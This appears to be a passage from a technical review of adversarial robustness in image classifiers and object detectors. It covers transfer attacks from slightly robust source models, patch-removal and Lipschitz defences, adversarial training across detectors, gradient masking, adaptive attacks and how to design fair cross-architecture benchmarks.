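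LGV gained almost nothing from the robust source. Before attacking, it trains the source further with a high learning rate, and Djilani and colleagues found that this destroyed the source's robustness. Under AutoAttack, the ten resulting models had 0% accuracy, while the ten versions that GHOST made from the same source averaged 51.54%. This loss of robustness is consistent with LGV's 81.34% success on the ordinary ResNet-50. Anyone who modifies a robust source before an attack should measure its robustness again afterwards.

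The strongest defences stopped most attacks, even those that used robust sources. On Swin-L, BASES reached about half of AutoAttack's success rate with robust sources and about a twentieth with ordinary ones. Square had a success rate of 8.65%. It is a useful check because it uses no source, so a mismatch between source and target can't explain its result.

### Slightly robust sources for ordinary targets

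Djilani and colleagues compared only ordinary sources with very robust ones. *A Little Robustness Goes a Long Way* (Springer, Mitchell and Kenyon, 2021) used ten versions of ResNet-50, one with ordinary training and nine with adversarial training at budgets from 0.01 to 5. The most effective sources against ordinary targets were between the ordinary and the most robust versions, so ordinary sources are not always best.

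Their training budgets limit the total length of the perturbation. A perturbation of length 0.1, spread evenly over a 224 × 224 colour image, would change each value by about 0.07 on the 0–255 scale, and one of length 3 would change each by about 2. The attacks could change any value by up to 16.

They gave each of 1,000 ImageNet photographs a randomly chosen wrong label and counted how often the target returned it. The table gives the success rates in percent for five of the ten targets they list:

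| Target | Ordinary source | Source trained at 0.1 | Source trained at 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | 40.0 | 78.8 | 62.4 |
| ResNet-50 V2 | 15.3 | 64.5 | 59.5 |
| DenseNet-121 | 77.9 | 84.0 | 67.0 |
| ViT | 3.9 | 33.4 | 36.0 |
| CLIP | 0.4 | 11.2 | 26.7 |

(ViT is a vision transformer. CLIP is a model trained to match images with text, here also with a transformer.)

Earlier targeted attacks from a single source model had rarely transferred. A better attack method explains part of the improvement, since even attacks from the ordinary source had a 77.9% success rate on DenseNet-121. Making the source slightly robust improved transfer further, with the largest gains where the ordinary source did worst. Attacks from a convolutional network could now fool a transformer in a third of cases.

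The convolutional targets were most vulnerable to the source trained at 0.1, while the two transformers were more vulnerable to the one trained at 1. The best training budget also depends on the attack's loss function, so there is no single best budget for a tester to copy. The figures above are for a loss that directly raises the chosen label's score. With the more common cross-entropy loss, the source trained at 1 beat the source trained at 0.1 on eight of the ten targets, including VGG-16 and ResNet-50 V2.

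The pattern was different for classifiers trained to resist perturbations within a budget of 3. Attacks made with ordinary source models failed against them, and the success rate kept rising as the source model became more robust.

### Two explanations for the peak

Springer and colleagues attribute the peak to the features that networks learn. Ordinary networks rely on many fragile patterns, which may differ from one network to another. Slight adversarial training removes the most fragile patterns and leaves features that most networks use. Stronger training also removes patterns that ordinary targets depend on, so the attack no longer disturbs those targets.

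To test this, they altered photographs so that the source's second-to-last layer responded to each as if it were a different, chosen photograph. They then measured how similar the target's responses to the altered and chosen photographs were, where 1 means the responses point in the same direction. For ResNet-50 V2, the average similarity was 0.284 with an ordinary source, 0.510 with a source trained at 0.5 and 0.321 with one trained at 5. The averages for ViT followed the same pattern but were much lower, at 0.066, 0.206 and 0.086.

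This supports the explanation but doesn't prove it, because the similarity measure is itself a transfer test. If slight robustness makes perturbations transfer better for some other reason, the measured similarity will rise too.

Zhang and colleagues propose such a reason. They call a model smooth if its gradient changes little as the image changes. An attack takes many steps, and on a smooth source the direction that raises the loss at the start still raises it after a long way. Adversarial training makes a model smoother. At an image where the loss is already at a minimum, the gradient is zero, and the worst perturbation of length ε raises the loss by about

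$$\tfrac{1}{2}\,\sigma\varepsilon^2,$$

where σ measures how sharply the loss curves upwards. Training against that perturbation therefore pushes σ down.

In their measurements, smoothness improved quickly at small training budgets and then levelled off, while the similarity between the source's gradient and an ordinary target's fell gradually throughout. As the budget grows, attacks therefore transfer better at first, because the gain in smoothness outweighs the loss of similarity, and then worse, because similarity keeps falling after smoothness has levelled off.

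This account predicts that a slightly robust source should help more when the attack can move further from the original image. The table gives the success rates in percent for untargeted attacks, first from an ordinary source and then from a slightly robust one. ImageNette is a ten-class part of ImageNet:

| Largest pixel change | CIFAR-10, VGG-16 | CIFAR-10, DenseNet-121 | ImageNette, VGG-16 | ImageNette, MobileNetV2 |
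|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 42.3 → 50.3 | 70.7 → 65.3 | 11.2 → 14.7 | 7.6 → 15.3 |
| 8 | 71.4 → 82.7 | 93.0 → 92.2 | 28.7 → 52.1 | 18.3 → 59.3 |
| 16 | 90.6 → 95.8 | 98.6 → 98.6 | 61.7 → 96.5 | 49.3 → 97.5 |

The ImageNette results clearly fit the prediction. On CIFAR-10, success rates with changes of up to 16 are already too high to rise much further. With changes of up to 4, the budget RobustBench uses, the slightly robust source helped only a little on ImageNette's VGG-16 and hurt on CIFAR-10's DenseNet-121. The large gains Springer and colleagues reported with changes of up to 16 may therefore not carry over to smaller budgets.

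The two factors' correlations with attack success also changed with the attack budget. Against ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10, as the largest allowed pixel change grew from 4 to 16, the correlation with success fell from 0.91 to 0.76 for gradient similarity and rose from 0.54 to 0.75 for smoothness. These are correlations across differently trained source models, so they don't prove that either factor caused the success.

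The findings also qualify the conclusion of Demontis and colleagues that simpler, more stable models are better sources for transfer attacks on average. Heavy adversarial training produces very smooth models, but attacks built on them transfer poorly to ordinary targets because the two kinds of model have gradients that point in different directions.

### What a graded test looks like

Springer and colleagues varied the robustness of the source in ten steps. A test of defended targets has to vary the target's robustness as well. Zhang and colleagues did this on a small scale by training VGG-16 on CIFAR-10 at budgets of 0.01 and 0.05. They attacked both versions from an ordinary ResNet-18 and from a ResNet-18 with the same adversarial training as the target. The table gives the success rates in percent:

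| Target's training budget | Untargeted, ordinary source | Untargeted, matching source | Targeted, ordinary source | Targeted, matching source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 51.33 | 76.96 | 20.18 | 43.01 |
| 0.05 | 22.49 | 69.56 | 4.83 | 35.54 |

The larger training budget appears to cut the untargeted success rate by more than half with the ordinary source, but it cuts the rate by only about a tenth with the matching source. Most of the apparent improvement therefore comes from the growing difference between the ordinary source and the target. The contrast is similar for targeted attacks.

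Matching the source's training to the target's mattered more when the target was more robust. Zhang and colleagues also made sources smoother without adversarial examples, by penalising large gradients and favouring weights whose near neighbours also have a low loss. One such source reached 89.23% in untargeted attacks on the target trained at 0.01, better than the matching source. Against the target trained at 0.05, it reached only 47.11%, compared with 69.56% for the matching source.

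A fuller test would adversarially train one architecture at perhaps five budgets, starting at zero, and attack each version in three ways: directly, by transfer from an ordinary source model, and by transfer from a source model with similar robustness. If all three success rates fall as the training budget rises, the training has probably made the model harder to attack. If only the rate from the ordinary source falls, the main change is that this source no longer suits the target. If a direct attack does worse than a transferred one, that suggests gradient masking, as with patches trained on YOLO-NAS and tested on the same model.

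Such a test also separates robustness from architecture. The nine defended models used by Djilani and colleagues vary widely in robustness, but their architecture, size and training methods vary too. Djilani and colleagues recommend further work at varying robustness levels, but consider lightly defended models less relevant as targets because large models can now have strong adversarial training without losing clean accuracy. Even if they are right, lightly defended models still matter as sources of attacks.

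### How far this applies to detectors

All three studies tested classifiers, and Djilani and colleagues leave object detection to future work. The large detector comparisons don't show how the results change when the same detector is trained at several adversarial budgets.

The gradient argument should still apply, since it depends only on the loss responding to small changes in the image. Attacks computed on an ordinary YOLOv3 will therefore probably make an adversarially trained detector look more robust than it is. The size of the effect is much harder to predict, because a detector can fail in more ways than a classifier. For example, adversarial training might protect the class scores well but the boxes poorly.

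The defended Swin-L classifier and the DINO detector with a Swin-L backbone both resisted attacks computed on ordinary models, but only the classifier also resisted direct attacks. AutoAttack, with full access to the classifier, succeeded on about 26% of photographs, while the attention attack computed on DINO itself removed nearly all of the detector's mAP.

The ten ResNet-50s used by Springer and colleagues are a practical starting point for building graded detectors, because their weights are public and ResNet-50 is a common detector backbone. Developers could put each version into the same Faster R-CNN or DETR and train the detectors in the same way. But training a detector changes its backbone, and ordinary training might remove some of the robustness. LGV's extra training removed all of the robustness, though it used an unusually high learning rate. Testers would therefore have to measure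 each finished detector's robustness directly, because they couldn't reliably infer it from the budget used to train the backbone.

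## Does a defence shown on one detector protect another?

Defences often help on more than one detector, but how much they help and how much they reduce accuracy on clean images vary widely. Some defences are built into one detector's design, so using them on another detector means rebuilding and retraining it. Others clean the image before detection and can be used with any detector. In a comparison of nine defences of this second kind on 11 detectors, three defences each ranked first on at least two detectors. The defence with the best average made one detector perform slightly worse than it did with no defence.

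### How closely a defence depends on the detector

| Where the defence is | How it works | What a new detector needs |
|---|---|---|
| In the detector's design | Extra classes or special layers | New code and new training |
| In the detector's weights | Training on attacked images | New training, usually with new attacks |
| In the backbone | Adversarial training before the detector is built | A design that accepts this backbone, then detector training |
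| In front of the detector | Finding and covering patches, or cleaning the whole image | In principle, nothing |

Developers can sometimes move a defence from one detector to another. Adversarial YOLO (2021) adds a "patch" class to YOLOv2, so the network learns to detect patches as well as people. In *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors*, Zheng, Sun and colleagues (2025) used this modified YOLOv2 to find patches, covered the areas it detected, and then passed the image to a different detector.

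This defence helped against patches that hide people, but not against patches that make a detector see a person who isn't there. According to the supplement to *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors*, the modified YOLOv2 still recognises people, so these patches fooled it too, and it labelled them "person" and left them uncovered. On Faster R-CNN, average precision for the false people was 13.25% with the defence and 10.59% without it, where a higher score means a more successful attack.

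### Limiting how much a layer can amplify a change

Lébé, Prudent and colleagues (2026), in *LipSSD*, built a defence into the one-stage detector SSD. It limits the network's Lipschitz constant, the largest factor by which the network can amplify a change to its input. A network g with constant L satisfies

$$\|g(x+\delta)-g(x)\|_2\le L\,\|\delta\|_2 ,$$

where the double bars stand for total length. The constant of a whole network is at most the product of its layers' constants. If ten layers can each double a change, together they could enlarge it up to 1,024 times. If each layer has a constant of 1, the network can't enlarge it at all.

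Lébé and colleagues replaced SSD's convolutions with versions that have a constant of 1. They left one pooling layer with a constant of 3 and did not constrain the part that predicts box coordinates. They chose SSD partly because other designs are harder to constrain. Bounding a transformer's attention layers is still an open problem, and the region pooling in Faster R-CNN and some modules in newer YOLO versions also cause difficulties. They also present work on FCOS, another convolutional one-stage detector, so the method is not strictly limited to SSD.

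On VOC, the ordinary SSD had an mAP of 78.7% on clean images and at most 2.6% under six white-box attacks. LipSSD scored between 16.6% and 52.0% under the same attacks, but its mAP on clean images was only 56.6%. The attacks had a total perturbation length of 3, or about 1.5 per value on the 0–255 scale if spread evenly over the image.

The loss of clean accuracy depended heavily on the dataset. On KITTI's street scenes, clean mAP fell only from 79.8% to 76.8%, while mAP under an attack on box positions rose from 27.5% to 70.4%. On images of airport runways, clean mAP barely changed. The attacks on these two datasets were much weaker, changing each pixel value by about a tenth as much as the attacks on VOC, so the scores under attack can't be compared with those on VOC. The clean scores are a fairer comparison, and they suggest that a developer with few classes to recognise may lose much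 less clean accuracy by using this defence.

The constraint also worked well with adversarial training. Lébé and colleagues adversarially trained an ordinary SSD and a less strictly constrained LipSSD in the same way, then attacked both with a larger budget. The ordinary SSD did slightly better against the two attacks used in training. The LipSSD did better against the other four, with the largest gain on a mislabelling attack, where its mAP was 53.7%, compared with 38.4% for the ordinary SSD.

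In *Multi-Task Consistency-based Detection of Adversarial Attacks*, Chen, Monteuuis and Petit (2026) applied another built-in defence, RobustDet, to a Faster R-CNN trained for driving scenes. RobustDet's developers had tested it on SSD. It replaces each convolution with a weighted mix of several, and a separate network chooses the weights for each image. On the Faster R-CNN, it lowered clean mAP from 30.2% to 19.8% and raised mAP under attack from 0.18% to 6.2%. The defended detector still lost more than two-thirds of its clean mAP under attack.

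Chen and colleagues were comparing RobustDet with their own defence, and they acknowledge that better training settings might improve both scores. The result is therefore weak evidence of how well RobustDet could work on Faster R-CNN, but it shows that a developer can't simply copy the layers across and expect strong protection.

### Adversarial training on two detectors

Winter and colleagues took YOLOv3 and Faster R-CNN models already trained on COCO and trained them further on attacked VOC photographs. They made a separate training set from each attack, and several mixed sets. The table gives mAP in percent, first for YOLOv3 and then for Faster R-CNN. The numbers after CAA and EBAD are their ε settings, and the OSFD test images came from the same type of detector as the one under test:

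| Training images | Clean | CAA 30 | EBAD 50 | OSFD | Phantom Sponges |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary photographs | 75.8 / 80.4 | 17.1 / 8.0 | 28.1 / 30.2 | 8.3 / 3.6 | 63.9 / 65.1 |
| CAA 30 | 72.2 / 76.9 | 66.3 / 70.3 | 60.6 / 59.0 | 53.0 / 38.0 | 66.8 / 70.0 |
| EBAD 50 | 68.7 / 74.9 | 66.8 / 68.6 | 66.0 / 64.5 | 49.4 / 33.7 | 64.7 / 67.5 |
| OSFD | 73.5 / 74.5 | 65.1 / 65.5 | 53.5 / 51.5 | 69.1 / 67.4 | 65.4 / 68.0 |
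| Phantom Sponges | 74.1 / 78.1 | 35.4 / 19.5 | 36.2 / 33.9 | 27.3 / 7.9 | 73.0 / 75.0 |
| 75% OSFD, 25% EBAD 50 | 73.0 / 74.3 | 69.6 / 68.8 | 64.8 / 62.1 | 68.9 / 65.8 | 67.4 / 68.6 |

Training on OSFD, which distorts features to cause errors of any kind, also protected both detectors well against the mislabelling attacks CAA and EBAD. Training on CAA or EBAD gave much less protection against OSFD, especially on Faster R-CNN. Training on Phantom Sponges, which adds the same perturbation to every image, gave poor protection against every attack except Phantom Sponges itself.

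The mixed set is the best compromise on both detectors, although it doesn't have the highest score in every column. Its lowest score under attack was 64.8% on YOLOv3 and 62.1% on Faster R-CNN, compared with 53.5% and 51.5% for training on OSFD alone. A developer who expected only one of these attacks would usually do slightly better by training on that attack.

The loss of accuracy on clean images was less consistent between the detectors. Compared with further training on ordinary photographs, training on the mixed set lowered clean mAP by 2.8 points on YOLOv3 and 6.1 points on Faster R-CNN.

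Which weak attacks are useful for training also depends on the detector. After training on EBAD with ε set to 10, YOLOv3 scored only 38.1% against CAA 30, while Faster R-CNN scored 67.5%, nearly as high as after training on CAA itself. Testing either detector alone would have given a misleading impression of how well this training set works for the other.

Winter and colleagues recommend training only on attacked images, because adding ordinary ones to YOLOv3's training set recovered little clean accuracy and greatly reduced robustness. This advice is less clear for Faster R-CNN, where some developers would accept the trade-off. Attacking only a quarter of its training images with OSFD, instead of all of them, raised its clean mAP from 74.5% to 77.8% and its mAP against EBAD 50 from 51.5% to 55.7%, but lowered its mAP against OSFD from 67.4% to 58.0%.

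All the scores under attack may be too high. Winter and colleagues don't report recomputing the test attacks on the newly trained detectors, and some scores suggest they didn't. For example, YOLOv3 trained on OSFD scored 73.9% against CAA with ε set to 10, higher than its 73.5% on clean images. An attack computed on the trained model would be unlikely to improve its accuracy. If the attacks were computed on the original weights, the table measures resistance to transferred attacks, which can greatly overstate robustness, as tests of defended classifiers have shown.

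Results on two detectors, from 2015 and 2018, are enough to make mixed training a sensible first choice for other convolutional detectors, but not to recommend a particular mixture or predict its downsides. They are even less useful for DINO, because most of these attacks hardly affect it when computed on another model. Training DINO on images from those attacks might achieve little, so developers would first need attacks that work well on DINO itself.

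### Starting from a robust backbone

Developers could avoid some of this work by making the backbone robust first and then building different detectors on it. Li, Chen and Hu (2025) argue for the backbone's importance in *On the Importance of Backbone to the Adversarial Robustness of Object Detectors*. In a review of defences, Winter and colleagues call adversarially pre-trained backbones highly effective because they make a detector much more robust without changing its architecture.

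Experiments by Chen and colleagues suggest one reason why this might work across detector types. They attacked a Faster R-CNN with a ResNet-50 backbone, allowing pixel changes of up to 16, and tested the images on other detectors trained for the same driving scenes. The table gives mAP in percent and the relative drops that follow from it:

| Target | Shared with the source | Clean mAP | mAP under attack | Relative drop |
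|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN, ResNet-50 | Everything (the source itself) | 30.2 | 0.18 | 99 |
| RetinaNet, ResNet-50 | Backbone design | 28.7 | 2.2 | 92 |
| Faster R-CNN, ResNet-101 | Head design, similar backbone | 30.3 | 7.5 | 75 |
| Faster R-CNN, Swin-T | Head design | 31.8 | 17.0 | 47 |

Changing the backbone weakened the attack considerably, but changing the head made little difference. If much of a detector's weakness lies in its backbone, a more robust backbone should help detectors with different heads. But in the older VGG16 tests, sharing a backbone did not help attacks transfer, so this pattern doesn't hold for every attack and training method.

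A robust backbone doesn't guarantee a robust detector, since detector training may weaken the backbone's robustness and the new head can have its own weaknesses. A direct test would compare Faster R-CNN, FCOS and DETR built on the same robust backbone.

### Removing patches before detection

Patch removal seems to be the easiest defence to move to another detector. A separate program finds the patch, covers it with a plain colour and passes the image to the detector, without changing the detector's weights.

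Zheng and colleagues tested nine such defences on 11 detectors with 94 kinds of patch, each placed in 1,000 photographs. They made 88 of the patches by running eight attacks on every detector, and the other six with five other attacks. The attacks had white-box access to the detector, but in the main test the patches were not designed to evade the defence.

Three defences did best overall, and they find patches in different ways:

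- **PAD** looks for areas that don't fit their surroundings, using a large general-purpose segmentation model.
- **NAPGuard** is itself a detector, trained to find patches.
- **NutNet** is a network trained to reproduce clean images only, so the areas it reproduces badly are probably patches.

The table gives average precision for people, in percent, averaged over the patches that hide people. Bold marks the best defence for each detector:

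| Detector | No defence | PAD | NAPGuard | NutNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv2 | 21.7 | 67.2 | 64.8 | **68.7** |
| YOLOv3 | 28.4 | 86.7 | **88.5** | 85.4 |
| YOLOv4 | 40.0 | 75.6 | **86.6** | 82.8 |
| YOLOv5 | 46.0 | 82.3 | **83.9** | 80.9 |
| YOLOv7 | 65.1 | 76.0 | **77.7** | 63.7 |
| SSD | 16.6 | **69.2** | 65.5 | 69.2 |
| CenterNet | 14.7 | 69.0 | 64.0 | **71.0** |
| RetinaNet | 25.8 | 81.3 | 76.4 | **82.8** |
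| Mask R-CNN | 28.9 | 83.0 | 84.5 | **86.8** |
| Faster R-CNN | 46.4 | 80.1 | **85.8** | 84.0 |
| DDETR | 4.6 | **66.9** | 57.8 | 66.6 |

(CenterNet is a one-stage detector that finds objects by key points. DDETR is a relative of DETR.)

Zheng and colleagues rate NutNet best overall, but the three defences' averages across all detectors lie between 75.9% and 76.5%, so this ranking could easily change with a different set of detectors. NutNet has a clearer advantage in the worst case. Its lowest score for any combination of detector and patch was 55.8%, compared with 46.9% for NAPGuard and 41.0% for PAD.

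NAPGuard led NutNet by 14 points on YOLOv7 but was about 9 points behind the other two defences on DDETR, so a researcher who tested only recent YOLO models would choose it and miss its weaker result on DDETR. The broad division between strong and weak defences varies less across detectors. SAC, an older defence that uses a network trained to outline patches, scored well below all three on every detector except YOLOv7.

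On YOLOv7, NutNet did slightly more harm than good. One likely reason is that it also covers harmless parts of the image, which reduces some detectors' accuracy more than others'. On photographs without a patch, NutNet should cover the same areas whichever detector it is used with, but it lowered average precision by 1.1 points on Mask R-CNN, 6.0 on DDETR and 8.4 on YOLOv7. A defence's results can therefore vary between detectors, even if it can run in front of any of them.

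#### Different patches, different winners

The best defence also depends on the patch. The next table again gives average precision for people, in percent:

| Patch | No defence | PAD | NAPGuard | NutNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| T-SEA, optimised to transfer | 36.6 | 73.6 | **79.2** | 68.0 |
| AdvPatch, an early patch for hiding people | 33.9 | 68.4 | **74.4** | 72.3 |
| TC-EGA, a texture for clothing | 44.4 | 72.8 | 68.2 | **80.2** |
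| GNAP, a picture of a dog | 73.5 | **83.2** | 81.3 | 80.5 |
| DM-NAP, a dog made with a diffusion model | 71.2 | **84.6** | 74.0 | 81.3 |

The two natural-looking patches are harder to remove, and SAC improved the scores against them by less than 0.2 points. But they also fool detectors much less, so any defence has less lost accuracy to recover.

Earlier researchers thought natural-looking patches evade defences because their fine, high-frequency detail resembles their surroundings more closely. Zheng and colleagues found little difference in this detail between natural-looking patches and others. They argue that a defence learns what typical patches look like, and misses natural-looking ones because they look different. Retraining supports this explanation. After SAC was retrained on a more varied collection of patches, its average precision against a T-shirt pattern not in that collection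 rose from 34.3% to 64.5%. Against AdvCloak, which was also not in the collection, it rose from 4.2% to 71.3%, but retraining Adversarial YOLO in the same way raised its score only from 18.3% to 22.4%.

Testers still have to choose a detector, because how accurately a defence finds patches doesn't reliably show how well it stops attacks. NAPGuard located patches much more accurately than the other defences, but NutNet, whose accuracy was only average, left the lowest attack success rate. Covering part of a patch may be enough to break it, and covering the person along with the patch can be as harmful as the attack.

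PAD had that second problem when Zheng and colleagues tested it on printed patches. They photographed 30 kinds of patch with a phone at several distances, angles and light levels. PAD removed the patches but often mistook people for patches too, and many other defences did better. PAD also takes about 30 seconds per image, compared with about 0.07 seconds for NutNet.

### When a defence hides the gradient

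Some defences cause gradient masking, which means they make the attacker's gradients useless without removing the weakness. Suppose a developer rounds every pixel value to the nearest multiple of 16 before detection. 117, 118 and 119 all become 112, so a tiny change to a pixel at 118 has no effect on the output, and the gradient is zero. Projected gradient descent then has no gradient to follow, and the detector seems perfectly robust. But 121 becomes 128, so an attacker who raises the pixel from 118 to 121 changes the detector's input by 16.

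A rounding step can hide the gradient, but an attacker can still find changes that fool the detector by computing the gradient as if the step did not exist, or by attacking another detector and transferring the result. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) warned about defences of this kind in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*. Random steps can also hide the gradient, because its direction then varies slightly from run to run. An attacker can often recover a useful direction by averaging over many runs.

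A transferred attack that does more damage than a white-box attack under the same limits is a warning sign of gradient masking. Patches trained on YOLOv10, for example, did more damage to YOLO-NAS than patches trained on YOLO-NAS itself. Poor optimisation settings can also cause this.

Small gradients alone don't prove that a defence relies on gradient masking. In the constrained parts of LipSSD, the Lipschitz bound limits how far any change to the image, large or small, can move the class scores. Rounding flattens the gradient at most points but leaves large jumps in the scores between them.

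### Attacks adapted to the defence

Testing a defence with attacks made for an undefended detector shows how well it handles an attacker who doesn't know about it. In an adaptive attack, the attacker knows the defence and optimises the attack against the defence and the detector together. For example, LGS finds patches by the abrupt changes between neighbouring pixels, so an attacker can add a penalty for abrupt changes and produce a smooth patch that LGS misses.

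Zheng and colleagues adapted an attack to each defence. For NAPGuard and Adversarial YOLO, they added the defence's output to the attacker's loss. They found that adaptive attacks can largely bypass existing defences. SAC was easy to bypass, but PAD was hardly affected. DIFFender, which uses a diffusion model to find and repair patches, lost less of its effectiveness than NutNet did, although it had the lowest average of the nine defences against ordinary patches.

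They conclude that defences with complex or random components are relatively robust, but gradient masking could produce the same results. They couldn't compute gradients through PAD's segmentation model, so they attacked PAD indirectly, by making the patch resemble its surroundings. They attribute DIFFender's result to its randomness, which makes an adaptive attack harder to train. Both defences may be strong, but a better attack might defeat them.

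Zheng and colleagues give a more convincing explanation for two other defences, Jedi and Zmask. Jedi flags areas with unusually high entropy, a measure of how disordered the pixels are, and Zmask flags unusually strong activity inside the network. Their explanation is that patches need these properties to work, so an attacker who removes them to escape detection also weakens the patch.

Chen and colleagues show what adapting an attack involves. Their defence runs an object detector and a second model that outlines each object, then checks whether the two agree. An attack on one model usually leaves them disagreeing. The adaptive attacker therefore has to fool both models and make their errors match, which Chen and colleagues write as

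$$L_{\text{total}}=\beta L_{\text{con}}+(1-\beta)(L_{\text{det}}+L_{\text{seg}}).$$

L_det and L_seg measure the errors of the two models, L_con measures how similar their outputs are, and β sets the balance. The table gives both models' mAP in percent, and their agreement from 0 to 1:

| Attack | Detector's mAP | Outlining model's mAP | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 29.8 | 19.8 | 0.91 |
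| On the detector only | 0.04 | 7.1 | 0.10 |
| On both models | 0.12 | 0.37 | 0.34 |
| On both, with matching errors | 1.2 | 2.7 | 0.52 |

The adaptive attack did almost as much damage as the attack on the detector alone, and the agreement was five times as high. The defence still distinguished most attacked images from clean ones. Even with β at 0.995, a randomly chosen attacked image had a lower agreement score than a randomly chosen clean one about 95% of the time. Chen and colleagues note that the attacker's loss could be improved, so this figure may fall. The defence also depends on which two models it compares, and it worked best when they had similar designs and backbones.

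Certified defences prove that no attack within stated limits can succeed, however well the attacker knows the defence. ObjectSeeker, for example, covers many different parts of the image in turn and can work with any detector. But the proof depends on assumptions about the number and size of the patches, and the amount of computation rises steeply with each additional patch. In tests by Zheng and colleagues with one T-SEA patch on YOLOv3, ObjectSeeker reached an average precision of 69.2%, compared with 87.4% for NutNet. However, the patch was not designed to evade NutNet.

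## How should a test across architectures and robustness levels be set up?

The best patch defence changed from one detector to the next, and the measured benefit of adversarial training depended on which model the attack came from. A test for a general claim therefore has to vary the detector's design and its robustness level separately, and keep everything else the same. None of the large detector comparisons described so far does both. Some benchmarks of image classifiers come closer, and also show how easily unequal settings can reverse a ranking.

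### State the claim

Which models a test needs depends on what the tester wants to claim:

| Claim | What has to vary | What has to stay the same |
|---|---|---|
| Attack A transfers better than attack B | Sources and targets | Photographs, visibility of the changes, computing time |
| Transformer heads are more robust than convolutional ones | Head | Backbone, training data, robustness level |
| Adversarial training helps any detector | Training budget and detector family | Attacks, photographs, image size |

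Testers should also decide in advance what result would count against the claim. "Attack A transfers better" could mean that it does more damage on average or that it does more damage to every target. A tester who chooses between these meanings after seeing the results can make almost any attack look better.

### Choose targets that differ in one respect at a time

Testing on a narrow set of targets can lead a researcher to choose the wrong attack. In *Towards Evaluating Transfer-based Attacks Systematically, Practically, and Fairly*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2023) compared more than 30 attacks on 25 image classifiers. In one experiment, they used the same attack to generate images on ResNet-50, a convolutional network, and on ViT-B, a transformer. ResNet-50 was a far better source against two older convolutional networks, VGG-19 and Inception v3. Its images reduced their accuracy to 2.7%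 and 7.9%, compared with 28.3% and 36.4% for images from ViT-B. But over nine varied targets, ViT-B was slightly better, with an average accuracy of 28.8% compared with 32.0% for ResNet-50.

Comparing detectors that differ in only one respect helps explain why their robustness differs. Testing a variety of detectors isn't enough to do this, as DINO's resistance to transferred attacks showed. Comparing Faster R-CNN, FCOS and DETR with the same ResNet-50 backbone shows the effect of the head, and comparing Faster R-CNN with ResNet-50 and with Swin-T shows the effect of the backbone. Comparing a small and a large version of one YOLO model can show the effect of size.

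Very large collections don't solve this problem by themselves. *On the Trade-Off Between Transparency and Security in Adversarial Machine Learning* (2025) started with 190 image classifiers and used 18 of them as sources, six of which had defences. That is a good range of sources, but public collections rarely include the same network at several robustness levels. It also left out nine classifiers that did not work with at least one attack. This is reasonable, but a report should name them, because unusual designs are the most likely to be excluded, which makes the sample more conventional.

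#### A small grid

Suppose that a team trains three detectors with ResNet-50 backbones at three adversarial budgets, which gives nine targets. The team attacks each target directly and by transfer, and records the largest relative mAP drop. The percentages below are invented to show how to read such a grid:

| Detector | Ordinary training | Trained at ε = 2 | Trained at ε = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN | 95 | 60 | 40 |
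| FCOS | 96 | 62 | 41 |
| DETR | 94 | 75 | 70 |

With ordinary training, the three detectors look equally fragile. Training at ε = 4 reduces the drop by 45 points on average, but the reduction is 55 points for Faster R-CNN and FCOS and only 24 for DETR. Statisticians call this an interaction, meaning that the effect of one factor depends on the level of another. Detecting it requires testing more than one architecture, each at more than one robustness level.

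Each cell also needs the clean mAP, because a robust version can have a smaller relative drop and still be less accurate under attack.

With only one trained model per cell, a difference between cells may be due to chance in training. When Wu and colleagues retrained YOLOv3, its score against the same patch doubled. A team that can't train every detector twice should at least do so for two or three cells. If two training runs of the same detector differ by 15 points, a 10-point gap between two designs is weak evidence that one is more robust.

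### Keep sources and targets apart

A result counts as transfer only if the attacker didn't use the target, even indirectly, to create the attack. Sending the target trial images counts as indirect use, as does choosing the attack's settings by how well it works on the target. Li and colleagues tuned the settings on 500 separate photographs and ten classifiers, then repeated the test on 15 other classifiers. Their conclusions mostly held, although a different combination of attack and source ranked first.

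Architecture alone doesn't reliably predict which source model will work. Three of the transformers in that benchmark, ViT-B, DeiT-B and BEiT-B, have the same architecture but were trained differently. Images computed on them with one attack designed for transformers reduced the other classifiers' average accuracy to 35.9%, 18.6% and 24.7% respectively. *BlackboxBench* (Zheng, Yan and colleagues, 2023) also reports that adversarial examples transfer better between models trained with the same strategy. The source models should therefore differ in training as well as architecture.

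#### Choosing sources by similarity

Cox and Bunzel propose a more formal method in *Quantifying the Risk of Transferred Black Box Attacks*. They recommend measuring how similar each possible source is to the target and choosing both similar and dissimilar ones. Similar sources should share many of the target's weaknesses, and dissimilar sources may expose weaknesses that the similar ones miss.

Their measure is centred kernel alignment (CKA), which compares how two networks group the same images. The tester runs a set of images through both networks and records the features from a chosen layer of each. For the first network, the tester makes a table K in which the entry K_ij says how similar the features of images i and j are. A table L does the same for the second network. After centring both tables, which makes every row and column average zero, the score is

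$$\mathrm{CKA}=\frac{\sum_{i,j}K_{ij}L_{ij}}{\sqrt{\sum_{i,j}K_{ij}^2}\;\sqrt{\sum_{i,j}L_{ij}^2}} .$$

This is the cosine of the angle between the two tables, and it runs from 0 to 1.

In a small example with three photographs, each network produces a single feature. Network A gives the values 1, 1 and −2, so it groups the first two photographs together. Network B gives 1, −2 and 1, so it groups the first and third. If the similarity of two photographs is the product of their values, the top of the fraction is (1 − 2 − 2)² = 9 and the bottom is 6 × 6 = 36, so the CKA of A and B is 0.25. Network C gives −1, −1 and 2, which are A's values with the signs reversed. It groups the photographs as A does, so the CKA of A and C is 1. Real comparisons need many more images, because with only a few, unrelated networks can get high scores by chance.

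Cox and Bunzel suggest treating a source as similar if its CKA with the target is at least about 0.55 and as dissimilar if it is at most about 0.35. They recommend more than two sources, preferably five or more, with at least one from each group. The thresholds come from an earlier finding that most convolutional classifiers have a CKA between 0.32 and 0.57, with a median of about 0.45. Both thresholds are close to the ends of this usual range, so a tester may find few sources that meet either. Cox and Bunzel advise testers to adjust the thresholds to their own models.

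The paper contains no experiment of its own, so it doesn't show whether sources chosen in this way reveal more weaknesses than the same number chosen by family and training. When the method is applied to detectors, the score also depends on whether the tester compares layers from the backbone, the neck or the head. Two detectors could have very similar backbones and quite different heads. For now, CKA is a reasonable way to avoid choosing five near-copies, but there is no basis for treating 0.55 as a standard.

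#### A full matrix with a leave-one-out row

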